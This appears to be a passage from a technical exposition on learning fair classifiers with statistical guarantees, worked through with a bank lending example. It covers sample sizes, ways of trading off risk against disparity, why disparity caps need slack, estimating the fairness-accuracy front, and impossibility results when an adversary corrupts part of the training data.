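The same guarantee holds for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, with larger constants. The bank's credit-score cutoffs, for example, are infinite in number but produce only m + 1 different sets of approvals among m applicants. In general, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in a number of ways that grows no faster than m to the power d, so ln|H| gives way to a term of order d·ln m, and a finer argument removes the ln m. For equalized odds, Woodworth and colleagues obtain a sample size of order d/(ε²P) for excess risk ε, where P is the share of the rarest combination of group and label. (Classes of infinite VC dimension need a different treatment.)

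A bank with 1,000 classifiers can evaluate each one. The guarantee doesn't cover computing time, which becomes a problem for larger classes. Woodworth and colleagues show that, under a standard hardness assumption, learning to compete with the best non-discriminatory linear predictor takes exponential time in the worst case.

Agarwal and colleagues get around this in practice by adding a penalty for unfairness to the empirical risk. Suppose a classifier favours group 0, so that its disparity is r₀ − r₁. Adding λ times this gap to the empirical risk is the same as adding λ/p₀ for each approval in group 0 and subtracting λ/p₁ for each approval in group 1, where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the sample. If λ = 0.05 and group 0 is 10% of the sample, each approval adds 0.5 in group 0 and subtracts about 0.056 in group 1, on a scale where one mistake counts as 1. Ordinary software for weighted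 classification can then do the minimising. The user repeats this for a grid of positive and negative values of λ and picks a classifier from the results.

### Fairness has to enter the choice

Hardt and colleagues proposed learning the most accurate classifier first and then correcting its disparity using only its prediction and the person's group. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which this correction fails badly. With one choice of their parameter, half of all people have a positive label. Group membership matches the label for 90% of people and a feature x matches it for 80%, independently of group once the label is known. The most accurate predictor copies group membership and has risk 0.10. The correction can then use only group membership, so it can achieve fairness only by ignoring it, which leaves a risk of 0.50. Copying x would have been perfectly fair with a risk of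 0.20. Among all deterministic rules based on x and group membership, copying x has the lowest weighted objective for equal opportunity whenever λ exceeds 0.25. For somewhat smaller λ, the best rule predicts a positive label when either x or group membership indicates one, which has risk 0.15 and disparity 0.20.

A learner that considers disparity from the start faces a different difficulty. With many classifiers to choose from, some will look fairer on the sample than they are, and the learner is likely to pick one of these. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this can happen by constructing a finite class in which, with probability at least one half, the most accurate classifier that looks fair on the sample has a true disparity that increases with the size of the class.

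Their remedy uses half of the sample to choose a classifier and the other half to correct it by randomly changing some predictions, at rates that depend on the group. The correction involves only four probabilities, so the remaining disparity does not depend on the number of classifiers in the class. However, the final rule uses group membership, makes some predictions at random and may lie outside the class.

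### Points that no weight selects

The guarantee covers the weighted objective for any λ fixed in advance. As the bank's classifier h₂ showed earlier, though, some points on the front do not minimise it for any λ. Three other classifiers show what this means for a learner:

| Classifier | Risk | Disparity | Weighted objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.40λ |
| f₂ | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 + 0.28λ |
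| f₃ | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 + 0.10λ |

None of the three dominates another. f₂ beats f₁ only when λ is above 1.5, because its disparity is 0.12 lower but its risk is 0.18 higher. It beats f₃ only when λ is below 2/3, so no λ makes f₂ the best of the three. It comes closest at λ = 1, where it scores 0.56 and the other two score 0.50.

More data does not help the learner find f₂. At λ = 1, a learner whose objective is within 0.05 of the best cannot return f₂, so the 255,000 examples in the earlier table are enough to exclude it with high probability. A policymaker who would consider f₂ a sensible compromise will never see it, however finely she varies λ. Wei and Niethammer observe that almost all methods that build fairness into training minimise an error plus λ times an unfairness measure, and so share this limitation.

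A disparity cap finds f₂, which is the most accurate classifier allowed when the cap is at least 0.28 but below 0.40. Chebyshev scalarisation also finds it, by minimising the larger of the two weighted objectives, max{R(h), wD(h)}. With w = 1, the three classifiers score 0.40, 0.28 and 0.40, and f₂ has the lowest score for every w between 0.70 and about 1.43. Wei and Niethammer first subtract from each objective the best value that any classifier achieves, which makes the weights easier to interpret. They note that the method needs no more computation than a weighted sum.

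It needs no more data either. If the risk estimates are accurate to within s and the disparity estimates to within b, then the estimate of the larger of R and wD is accurate to within the larger of s and wb. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

Unlike a weighted sum, Chebyshev scalarisation can give a classifier the same score as one that dominates it. A fourth classifier with risk 0.28 and disparity 0.20 would dominate f₂, yet at w = 1 both would score 0.28, because only the larger number counts. Wei and Niethammer therefore warn that a solution may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. On a sample, f₂ might even score slightly lower by chance. The usual remedy is to add ρ(R + D) to the score, with a small ρ > 0, so that the smaller number also counts. If the learner's output is then within ε of the best score, any classifier that dominates it is better by at most ε/ρ in risk and in disparity.

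A learner that may randomise can instead toss a fair coin between f₁ and f₃. This gives a risk of 0.25 and a disparity of at most 0.25, both lower than f₂'s.

### Why a cap needs slack

No learner can guarantee that it will return the most accurate classifier whose disparity is at most τ, because it cannot reliably distinguish a disparity of exactly τ from one slightly above it.

Suppose disparity is capped at 0.20 and the class contains two classifiers, h with risk 0.10 and g with risk 0.30 and disparity 0. In population A, h has a disparity of exactly 0.20, so h is the right answer. Population B is the same except for one in a million members of the smaller group, whom h treats differently. This raises h's disparity to 0.200001, so the right answer becomes g. If the smaller group is 10% of the population, a sample of a million examples has at most a 10% chance of including any of these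 members. Otherwise, samples from A and B look the same, so the learner must return the same classifier for both, which is wrong for one of them. Its probabilities of failing in A and in B therefore add up to at least 0.9, so it fails at least 45% of the time in one of them. With a larger sample, a smaller difference between the populations has the same effect.

A learner can still succeed eventually in each population. It could accept classifiers whose sample disparity exceeds the cap by no more than n^(−1/4), an allowance that shrinks more slowly than the sampling error. With enough examples, it would almost always accept h in population A and reject it in population B. But the allowance falls below 0.01 only after 100 million examples, so the learner needs more than that to reliably reject a classifier whose disparity is 0.01 above the cap, and smaller excesses require even more. A PAC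 guarantee requires one sample size that works for every excess, however small.

A disparity cap of zero is hard to meet even on the sample. Woodworth and colleagues point out that if one group has two relevant members in the sample and the other has three, the first group's rate can be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the second's 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates can match only at 0 and 1. Woodworth and colleagues instead test whether a classifier's disparity is zero or at least α. If the rarest combination of group and label has a probability of 10% and δ = 0.05, their bound for this test is about 414,000 examples at α = 0.05. The bound rises a hundredfold each time α falls tenfold.

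With some slack, the problem disappears. Let s be the error bound for risk and b the error bound for disparity, which is the sum of the two group errors. The learner minimises the empirical risk among classifiers with D̂(h) ≤ τ + b. The best classifier that truly meets the cap τ has a sample disparity of at most τ + b, so it remains eligible, and the learner's output has a risk at most 2s higher. The output's true disparity is at most τ + 2b. For the class of 1,000 classifiers and P0 = 0.1, this gives:

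| Examples | Excess risk at most | Disparity above the cap at most |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| 255,000 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The shortage of data on the smaller group now affects only the disparity. Agarwal and colleagues find the same for their learner, which returns a randomised classifier. Its excess error shrinks as the whole sample grows, while its excess disparity shrinks as the number of examples from each group grows, so they allow more slack for smaller groups.

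A bank under a strict legal limit may be unwilling to exceed τ at all. It can lower the cap on the sample to τ − b, and its classifier will then meet the true cap with high probability. However, the guarantee then compares the classifier's risk only with that of classifiers whose disparity is at most τ − 2b. With 255,000 examples and τ = 0.20, the cap on the sample is about 0.18 and the limit for the comparison is 0.16.

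In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, a 2020 conference paper, Chamon and Ribeiro count a learner as successful if it comes within ε of the best risk and within ε of meeting each requirement. They conclude that constraints do not make learning harder in principle, because a class is learnable with them exactly when it is learnable without them. In their result, learning takes a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² from each distribution that a requirement refers to, so a requirement that refers to the smaller group takes that many examples from that group.

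The rule they name as the learner, however, applies the original cap to the sample without slack. If the best classifier lies exactly on the cap, it exceeds the cap in about half of all large samples. In population A, where h is such a classifier, the rule then rejects h and returns g, whose risk is 0.20 higher. The conclusion still holds for a finite class if the rule allows for sampling error.

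### Close in value, far apart on the front

How much a bank's risk rises when it tightens its cap depends on the shape of the front. Let φ(τ) be the lowest risk of any classifier with disparity at most τ. Suppose one classifier has disparity 0.17 and risk 0.10, and the next fairer one has disparity 0.15 and risk 0.30. The first meets the legal limit of 0.20. But with 255,000 examples, its sample disparity could be as high as 0.19, an error of 0.02. The lowered cap of 0.18 would then exclude it, and the bank would end up with the second classifier, whose risk is 0.20 higher.

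Rothblum and Yona (2021) make this point about their own learner in *Consider the Alternatives*. It matches the accuracy only of classifiers that meet a slightly stricter fairness requirement. They note that the resulting difference in accuracy could be substantial, because a class may contain two classifiers with almost the same imbalance and very different accuracy. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether φ is Lipschitz, that is, whether there is a constant K such that changing the cap by x never changes the lowest risk by more than Kx. With K = 1, lowering the effective cap from 0.20 to 0.16 would raise the bank's lowest risk by at most 0.04. For a finite class, φ is a step function, so no such K exists if the range of caps includes a step. The guarantee is strong except near a step, and the bank does not know in advance where the steps are.

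Conversely, two classifiers can have almost the same risk but very different disparities. Rothblum and Yona consider two groups with base rates of 0.49 and 0.51 and no information about people except their group. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate rule approves everyone in the second group and nobody in the first. It has risk 0.49 and disparity 1, the maximum possible. Approving everyone has risk 0.50 and disparity 0. If λ is very small, a learner that comes within 0.01 of the best weighted objective may return either rule.

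This can also happen with a larger λ, as in the earlier tie between h₁ and h₄ at λ = 0.4. In all these cases, the guarantee holds, since no classifier in the class is much better than the learner's output on the chosen objective. But the guarantee does not ensure that a second sample would lead to a similar classifier. A policymaker who cares about this can look at the whole estimated front before choosing, instead of fixing λ or τ beforehand.

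### Estimating the front in practice

The bank can estimate the whole front from one sample, since the error bounds hold for all classifiers at once. Let φ̂(τ) be the lowest empirical risk among classifiers with a sample disparity of at most τ. Every such classifier has a true disparity of at most τ + b, and every classifier with a true disparity of at most τ − b is among them. Hence, for all caps together,

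φ(τ + b) − s ≤ φ̂(τ) ≤ φ(τ − b) + s.

With 255,000 examples, the estimated curve is accurate to within about 0.005 in risk after a horizontal shift of at most 0.02. With 25,000 examples, the error in risk rises to about 0.015 and the maximum shift to 0.064. For classes too large to check every classifier, Rothblum and Yona solve the problem at evenly spaced caps, which adds the distance between neighbouring caps to the error in disparity.

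Common research datasets are often too small for such guarantees to be tight. Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on the Adult census data (48,842 people), a Dutch census (60,420), law students taking the bar exam (20,649) and the COMPAS data on reoffending (7,918), training on three quarters of each. For COMPAS, that leaves about 5,900 people. Even if the two racial groups were equally large, the bound for 1,000 classifiers would guarantee only that each measured disparity is within 0.09 of its true value.

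The measured results were better than such bounds might suggest. On held-out data, almost all the methods the researchers compared removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The relative increase in error was largest on the Dutch census data. Their own method generally matched or dominated the others. Relabelling training examples, an older approach, often gave classifiers that were not on the front.

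Such experiments show what particular methods achieve, which may be worse than what is possible. Several papers from 2026 estimate the best possible front over all classifiers, including those that use group membership. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, show that for a wide range of fairness measures this front consists of threshold rules. Each group has its own threshold, or sometimes two, and the decision depends on whether a person's probability of a positive label is above or below it. Locating the front requires only the distribution of these probabilities in each group. A bank with a finite class can use this front as an outer limit, because the bank's own front can touch it but never cross it. A large distance between the two is evidence that a richer class would contain a less discriminatory alternative, which matters in discrimination cases.

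Sharma and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator. It takes each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that the person's label is positive. For demographic parity, the best rule at a given λ moves each group's threshold from 1/2 by λ divided by twice that group's share, raising one threshold and lowering the other. With λ = 0.05 and a disadvantaged minority of 10%, the thresholds are 0.25 for the minority and about 0.53 for the majority. They use one part of the data to estimate the thresholds and the other to estimate the resulting risk and disparity. For this λ and P0, their bound requires about 22,000 soft labels to place the minority's threshold within 0.05 at δ = 0.05, and about 34,500 more to estimate the risk equally well.

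They tested the estimator on synthetic Gaussian data, on CIFAR-10H images, whose soft labels are averages of human judgments, and on the Adult dataset. Averaged over five runs, the estimator's curve had lower error at each level of disparity than the curves of three competing methods, including Agarwal and colleagues', and it varied least between runs. A fourth method, MIFPO, gave an even lower curve for demographic parity in almost all cases. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO optimises a different lower bound, which may be lower than any classifier can achieve.

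The Gaussian results are the strongest evidence because the true probabilities are known. On Adult, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, and errors in that model carry over to the estimated front. The guarantees apply to one λ at a time and extend to a grid of values chosen beforehand. But the algorithm chooses each new λ after seeing the previous estimates, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this case needs a further proof.

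Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, study how to move along the front after training, for example when a regulator tightens a fairness limit. They keep a trained model's scores and change only the group thresholds, which a binary search finds quickly. Earlier methods that do this often lose accuracy, so Sakata and Fukuchi train the model's internal features to place people close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. These people's decisions change first when the limit is relaxed, so even a small relaxation brings a large gain in accuracy. On real datasets, the method gave consistently better trade-offs than a standard threshold method and was competitive with methods that retrain the model for every new limit.

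The binary search applies the limit to the sample without slack, so the true disparity may exceed it. The excess should be modest because thresholds on a fixed score form a very simple class. If the score comes from separate data, about 880 examples from each group are enough to estimate the approval rates at all thresholds to within 0.05, with probability 0.95. That is fewer than the 2,340 needed for the 1,000 arbitrary classifiers.

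## Two classifiers, four points and a corrupted sample

The guarantee for finite classes assumes that every example in the sample is a genuine draw from the population. In practice, surveys are hard to verify, crowdsourced labels contain mistakes, and someone may falsify entries on purpose. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that if an adversary controls even a small part of the sample, there is a class of just two classifiers for which no learner can reach the Pareto front, however much data it has.

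### The malicious adversary

The type of adversary they use goes back to a 1985 paper by Valiant. A malicious adversary of power α corrupts a sample as follows:

1. The sample starts as n independent draws from the clean distribution.
2. A biased coin marks each example with probability α, independently of the others. α is below 0.5.
3. The adversary replaces the marked examples with anything it likes. It can invent the features, the group and the label, but it can't touch the unmarked examples.

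The learner then receives all n examples without the marks. With 4,000 examples and α = 0.05, the adversary controls about 200 of them. It knows the clean distribution, the clean sample and the learner, and it has unlimited computing power. The learner's output must still perform well on the clean distribution.

Few real errors are this malicious. Researchers study such a strong opponent because a learner that withstands it also withstands every milder problem affecting the same share of the data, so nobody has to guess in advance what the errors look like.

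*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines several versions of this adversary. In the standard version, the adversary chooses each replacement as the examples arrive, without knowing the later ones. In the "strong" version, which Konstantinov and Lampert use, it sees the whole sample first. Under "nasty" noise, it also chooses which examples to corrupt. The impossibility result holds for all three, because the adversary in its proof only tosses a fair coin for each marked example and ignores the rest of the sample.

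### The theorem

Let P0 be the minority share, as before, and let P1 = 1 − P0 be the share of the larger group. For demographic parity, the theorem is as follows:

For every α below 0.5 and every P0 between 0 and 0.5, there is a finite class H with the following property. For every learner, there are a clean distribution with minority share P0, an adversary of power α and a classifier h* in H such that, with probability at least 1/2, the learner's output h satisfies both

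R(h) − R(h*) ≥ min{ α/(1 − α), 2·P0·P1 }

and

D(h) − D(h*) ≥ min{ α/(2·P0·P1·(1 − α)), 1 }.

The sample size doesn't appear in either bound.

As in any PAC guarantee, the learner is fixed before the distribution, and here it is also fixed before the adversary. The designer may know the class, α, P0 and every strategy the adversary might use, but not which population the data will come from.

### Two populations that differ in two profiles

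The proof constructs the class and the distributions explicitly. In lending terms, the bank sees only four applicant profiles, x₁ to x₄. There are two possible populations, Q₃ and Q₄, and two classifiers, g₃ and g₄. A population's subscript gives the profile of the group 0 members who would repay, and a classifier's subscript gives the profile it approves. Let η = α/(1 − α), and suppose for now that η is at most 2·P0·P1.

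| Profile | Share of applicants | In Q₃ | In Q₄ | g₃ | g₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | P1 − η/2 | group 1, would repay | group 1, would repay | approve | approve |
| x₂ | P0 − η/2 | group 0, would default | group 0, would default | refuse | refuse |
| x₃ | η/2 | group 0, would repay | group 1, would default | approve | refuse |
| x₄ | η/2 | group 1, would default | group 0, would repay | refuse | approve |

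Both populations contain a few group 0 members who would repay and the same number of group 1 members who would default. The bank only needs to find out which of these two sets of people has profile x₃ and which has x₄.

In Q₃, g₃ makes no mistakes, so its risk is 0. The classifier g₄ is wrong about everyone with profile x₃ or x₄, so its risk is η.

g₃ approves a share η/(2·P0) of group 0 and a share 1 − η/(2·P1) of group 1. Its disparity is therefore

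D(g₃) = 1 − η/(2·P1) − η/(2·P0) = 1 − η/(2·P0·P1),

because 1/P0 + 1/P1 = 1/(P0·P1) when the two shares add up to 1. g₄ approves nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1, so its disparity is 1.

In Q₃, g₃ dominates g₄. The risk of g₃ is lower by η and its disparity by η/(2·P0·P1), which are the two bounds in the theorem. In Q₄, the profiles x₃ and x₄ are swapped, so g₄ dominates g₃ by the same amounts.

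### What the adversary inserts

If the clean population is Q₃, the adversary replaces each marked example with one of two false ones, each with probability 1/2. One is a group 1 member with profile x₃ who defaulted, and the other is a group 0 member with profile x₄ who repaid. Such people exist in Q₄ but not in Q₃. If the clean population is Q₄, the adversary does the reverse and inserts the people with profiles x₃ and x₄ who exist only in Q₃.

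An example remains genuine with probability 1 − α, so a genuine example with profile x₃ appears in the sample with probability (1 − α)·η/2. Since η = α/(1 − α), this equals α/2. A false example with profile x₃ also appears with probability α/2, and the same holds for x₄. Genuine and false examples of these two profiles are therefore equally common, whichever population is the real one.

With α = 0.05 and P0 = 0.2, a sample of 4,000 contains the following numbers on average:

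| Example | If the population is Q₃ | If the population is Q₄ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, group 1, repaid | 2,940 genuine | 2,940 genuine |
| x₂, group 0, defaulted | 660 genuine | 660 genuine |
| x₃, group 0, repaid | 100 genuine | 100 false |
| x₃, group 1, defaulted | 100 false | 100 genuine |
| x₄, group 1, defaulted | 100 genuine | 100 false |
| x₄, group 0, repaid | 100 false | 100 genuine |

The totals are the same in both columns. In an actual sample the counts of 100 would vary by chance, but this doesn't help the learner. Each corrupted example is an independent draw from the same distribution in both cases, so any sample is equally likely under Q₃ and Q₄.

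Half of the applicants with profile x₃ are labeled as having repaid and the other half as having defaulted, so the learner can detect that something is wrong but can't determine which half is false. Blanc and colleagues study algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, which are pairs with the same features and opposite labels. Here, such an algorithm would discard nearly everyone with profile x₃ or x₄ and keep the applicants on whom g₃ and g₄ agree.

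### Why every learner fails on one of the populations

For any learner and any sample size, let p be the probability that the learner returns g₃. The corrupted samples have the same distribution in Q₃ and Q₄, so p is the same in both. The learner returns the wrong classifier with probability 1 − p in Q₃ and p in Q₄. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, which completes the proof for η up to 2·P0·P1.

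The population on which the learner fails may depend on the sample size. For example, a learner that returns g₃ when n is odd and g₄ when n is even would always be right about Q₃ at odd sample sizes and always wrong about it at even ones. But a PAC guarantee must hold for both populations at every sufficiently large sample size, which is impossible for δ below 1/2.

Konstantinov and Lampert remark that a finer analysis might give a failure probability above 1/2. That would take a larger class, at least if the learner may choose at random. With only g₃ and g₄ to choose from, a learner that ignores the sample and picks one with equal probability is wrong exactly half of the time in either population. Using the corrupted sample gives no improvement over this random choice.

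In the remaining case, the minority is so small that η exceeds 2·P0·P1. The adversary then has more power than it needs, so it leaves some of the marked examples unaltered. For example, with α = 0.05 and P0 = 0.02, 2·P0·P1 is 0.0392. The adversary alters only three quarters of the marked examples, which reduces its effective power to about 0.038, and the two populations are built with η = 0.0392. The right classifier now has zero risk and is perfectly fair, approving 98% of each group. The wrong one has a risk of 0.039 and a disparity of 1, the largest possible.

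### The method of induced distributions

The method behind this proof comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. The clean distribution and the adversary together produce the induced distribution, from which the learner draws its examples. The method is to find two or more clean distributions that require different answers, and an adversary for each, such that the induced distributions are identical. The learner then can't tell from its examples which clean distribution it faces, so it can only guess. If there are k such clean distributions and no answer is good for two of them, the learner's success probabilities on them add up to at most 1, so it fails with probability at least 1 − 1/k on at least one of them.

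Kearns and Li used the method for accuracy alone. They showed that if the adversary's power α is at least ε/(1 + ε), no learner can guarantee a risk below ε. In their setting, the learner requests positive and negative examples separately. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a shorter version with a single source of examples. Two classifiers agree on a point u and disagree on a point v, which has probability ε. The adversary replaces every marked example with a wrongly labelled v. Correctly labelled examples of v then appear with probability (1 − α)·ε and wrongly labelled ones with probability α. If α = ε/(1 + ε), these probabilities are equal, and the learner can't tell which label is correct.

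Solving for ε gives ε = α/(1 − α), which is the risk bound in the fairness theorem. The accuracy half of that theorem is therefore the older result, which applies to almost any class because it needs only two classifiers that agree at one point and disagree at another. Konstantinov and Lampert extend it by splitting v into two profiles that belong to different groups and have opposite labels. A mistake about v then lowers one group's approval rate and raises the other's, so the inaccurate classifier is also the more unfair one.

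Nasty noise does roughly twice as much damage as malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues recall that the lowest error a learner can guarantee with a deterministic rule is α/(1 − α) under malicious noise and 2α under nasty noise. A malicious adversary mostly overwrites irrelevant examples, so it adds false evidence but removes little genuine evidence. A nasty adversary picks which examples to replace, so each replacement can add false evidence and remove genuine evidence. Suppose x₃ and x₄ each make up a share α of the population, and the adversary converts half of the examples with these profiles into their opposites. It then alters a share α of the sample, and Q₃ and Q₄ again become indistinguishable. With α = 0.05 and P0 = 0.2, the wrong classifier has an excess risk of 0.10 and an excess disparity of 0.31, compared with 0.053 and 0.16 under malicious noise.

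### How large the failure is

The table gives the theorem's lower bounds on excess risk and excess disparity, in that order.

| Minority share | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 and 0.02 | 0.053 and 0.11 | 0.111 and 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.010 and 0.03 | 0.053 and 0.16 | 0.111 and 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 and 0.11 | 0.053 and 0.55 | 0.095 and 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 and 0.51 | 0.020 and 1 | 0.020 and 1 |

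The excess risk roughly equals the share of corrupted data, unless the minority is very small. The excess disparity depends much more on the minority's size. At α = 0.05, it rises from 0.16 to 0.55 as the minority share falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and reaches 1 once the share drops below about 0.027.

The reason is the same as with clean data, where the smaller group's approval rate was the hardest to estimate. A wrong decision about 100 people changes the approval rate by 13 percentage points in a group of 760, but by only 3 in a group of 3,040. Konstantinov and Lampert conclude that the adversary can cause a large disparity unless the share of corrupted data is small compared with the minority share.

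These figures are differences from the best classifier in the class, which may itself be unfair. With P0 = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the right classifier approves 13% of group 0 and 97% of group 1, so its disparity is already 0.84, and the wrong classifier's is 1. The base rates of the populations in the proof differ so much that no accurate classifier could come close to demographic parity. A slightly different pair of populations, described at the end of this discussion, avoids this.

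Equal opportunity doesn't have this complication, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. Here Konstantinov and Lampert add a fifth profile, so that group 0 also has members whom both classifiers correctly approve. The right classifier then has zero risk and zero disparity. As long as the corruption is not too large, the wrong one has an excess risk of α/(1 − α) and an excess disparity of α/(2·(1 − α)·P10), where P10 is the share of the population that belongs to group 0 and would repay. In the bank's original example, P10 was 0.08 (80 of 1,000 applicants). With α = 0.05, the learner therefore risks a disparity of 0.33 even though a perfect classifier was available.

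The adversary can also cause unfairness without reducing accuracy. Suppose that in both populations everyone with profile x₃ or x₄ would repay, and that one of these profiles belongs to each group. g₃ and g₄ each wrongly refuse one of the profiles, so both have a risk of η/2. The fairer classifier refuses the profile from the larger group. This time the false examples differ from genuine ones only in the recorded group, and the learner again has to guess. With P0 = 0.2 and α = 0.05, a wrong guess doesn't reduce accuracy but raises the disparity by 0.16. Konstantinov and Lampert find this more worrying in practice than the first result, because people tend to notice an inaccurate model. A bank that doesn't record group membership when it makes decisions could use the unfair classifier for years without noticing.

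### What exactly goes wrong

The class contains two classifiers, the fewest that leave the learner a choice. With clean data and P0 = 0.2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 83,000 examples are enough for the learner of the previous section to come within 0.05 of the best weighted objective under every clean distribution. Telling Q₃ from Q₄ takes far fewer, because one genuine example with profile x₃ or x₄ is enough, and a clean sample of 56 contains at least one with probability 0.95.

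After the corruption, no number of examples is enough, because Q₃ and Q₄ have the same induced distribution and more data would only give the learner a more precise estimate of it. Uniform convergence still holds, in that the sample estimates converge for both classifiers at once, but they converge to the wrong values.

Random errors are much less harmful. Suppose each label in the sample is reversed at random with probability 0.05, and nothing else changes. A classifier with true risk R then disagrees with a share 0.05 + 0.9·R of the recorded labels. Diochnos emphasises that this preserves the classifiers' true order, so minimising disagreements still finds the best one. In Q₃, g₃ would disagree with 5% of the labels and g₄ with 9.7%. By the bound he presents, about 3,900 examples are enough to choose correctly with probability 0.95. The estimates of demographic parity would not change,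 because approval rates don't depend on labels.

A small amount of data known to be clean would also solve the problem. Konstantinov and Lampert cite earlier work in which a small trusted dataset greatly improved learning from corrupted data, and they recommend strict data collection. In this example, the verified records of 56 randomly chosen applicants are more useful to the bank than a million records of which 5% may be false.

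The learner's output fails under all three meanings of reaching the front. With P0 = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the right classifier dominates the wrong one by 0.053 in risk and 0.16 in disparity, so the wrong one is not close to any point on the front. Its weighted objective is 0.053 + 0.164·λ above the best, so it is suboptimal for every choice of λ. Only the right classifier meets a disparity cap of 0.9.

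The bounds go to zero as α does. At α = 0, nobody has profile x₃ or x₄, so the two populations are identical and the two classifiers make the same decisions. The hard populations are chosen to match the adversary's power. If α drops from 0.05 to 0.04 but the populations stay the same, a sample of 4,000 contains about 202 genuine examples with these profiles and at most about 160 false ones. The learner can then go with the majority and, with enough data, will almost always be right. A weaker adversary can still defeat it, but only in populations where x₃ and x₄ are rarer and a mistake about them matters less. The bounds don't settle whether some learner can keep its losses close to them in every population.

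The failure also depends on the learner being proper, because the class contains no compromise between g₃ and g₄. A classifier outside the class that approves x₁, x₃ and x₄ would be wrong only about the group 1 members who would default. In both populations, its risk would exceed the right classifier's by 0.026 and its disparity by 0.033. A learner that could return it would not have to guess. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, stress that the theorem concerns proper learners on an artificial class, and they get around it by using randomised classifiers.

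### Adding a classifier that approves everyone

Suppose the bank adds a third classifier, c, which approves everyone and therefore has zero disparity. It is wrong about the applicants who would default, who are everyone with profile x₂ and the group 1 members with profile x₃ or x₄. Its risk is therefore (P0 − η/2) + η/2 = P0 in both populations.

When η is below 2·P0·P1, neither g₃ nor g₄ has zero disparity, so nothing in the class dominates c. The pair (P0, 0) is on the front in Q₃ and in Q₄, and a learner can reach it without looking at the data. The right classifier for each population is also on the front, but the learner still can't tell which classifier is right.

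Whether c solves the bank's problem depends on λ. The table gives the weighted objectives for P0 = 0.2 and α = 0.05.

| λ | Right classifier | Wrong classifier | c | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.153 | 0.200 | right classifier |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.253 | 0.200 | right classifier |
| 1 | 0.836 | 1.053 | 0.200 | c |

The learner still fails at λ = 0.1. The best choice is the right classifier, but the learner has to guess which one that is. In one of the populations, with probability at least 1/2, it gets a value at least 0.069 above the best. Returning c would be worse than guessing wrong.

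At λ = 0.2, the learner's safe option is to return c, which is always 0.033 above the best value. If it guesses between g₃ and g₄ instead, it is either exactly right or 0.086 too high. The constant classifier becomes the best choice once 0.836·λ exceeds 0.2, at a λ of about 0.24. At λ = 1, a learner that always returns c is therefore optimal in both populations, whatever the adversary does.

However, c is only this good because the right classifier has such a high disparity in Q₃ and Q₄. Other populations bring the failure back. Suppose that half of each group would repay, and that 3,800 clean applicants divide up as follows:

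| Profile | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 280, would repay | 1,520, would repay |
| x₂ | 380, would default | 1,420, would default |
| x₃ | 100, would repay | none |
| x₄ | none | 100, would default |

In this population, g₃ makes no mistakes and approves 50% of each group, so it has zero risk and zero disparity. g₄ has a risk of 0.053 and a disparity of 0.16, because it approves 37% of group 0 and 53% of group 1. c has a risk of 0.50, so g₃ now dominates c too.

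The second population is the same with x₃ and x₄ swapped, so g₄ is the perfect classifier. The adversary from the proof can hide the difference as before. At λ = 1, the right classifier scores 0, the wrong one scores 0.217, and c scores 0.50. Every learner therefore scores at least 0.217 above the best value, with probability at least 1/2, in one of the two populations.

The constant classifier therefore doesn't guarantee a point on the front, and the enlarged class fails the PAC guarantee for every λ. Adding the classifier that refuses everyone wouldn't help either, because it is also wrong about half of these applicants.

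## How far from the front corrupted data leaves the best learner

In the populations just described, a learner that guesses wrong loses accuracy as well as fairness, so a bank that tests its classifier's accuracy on new applicants could notice the failure. An adversary that damages only fairness is worse for an auditor, because an accuracy test would not reveal the damage. Konstantinov and Lampert prove lower bounds on the damage in both cases and show that fairly ordinary learners come within a constant factor of these bounds. The constants are large, but much of their size comes from the proofs.

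### Unfair at the lowest possible risk

For demographic parity, the result is as follows. For every α below 0.5 and every minority share P0, there is a finite class on which every learner fails for some clean distribution and some adversary of power α. With probability at least 1/2, the learner's output h has the lowest risk in the class, and yet another classifier h* with the same risk satisfies

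D(h) − D(h*) ≥ min{ α/(2·P0), 1 }.

The construction changes one detail of the earlier one. T₃ and T₄ are two possible populations, and g₃ and g₄ are the same two classifiers as before. With α = 0.05 and P0 = 0.2, 3,800 clean applicants divide up like this:

| Profile | Applicants | In T₃ | In T₄ | g₃ | g₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2,940 | group 1, would repay | group 1, would repay | approve | approve |
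| x₂ | 660 | group 0, would default | group 0, would default | refuse | refuse |
| x₃ | 100 | group 0, would repay | group 1, would repay | approve | refuse |
| x₄ | 100 | group 1, would repay | group 0, would repay | refuse | approve |

Everyone with profile x₃ or x₄ would now repay, so the two populations differ only in who belongs to which group. Each classifier wrongly refuses 100 people and has a risk of 0.026. In T₃, the people g₃ wrongly refuses are in group 1, which lowers that group's approval rate by 3 percentage points. Those g₄ wrongly refuses are in group 0, which lowers that group's rate by 13 points, to zero. The disparity is 0.84 for g₃ and 1 for g₄.

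As before, the adversary inserts false examples that differ from genuine ones only in the recorded group. In a sample of 4,000, x₃ and x₄ then each have about 100 records from each group, whichever population is real, so the learner has to guess which it is.

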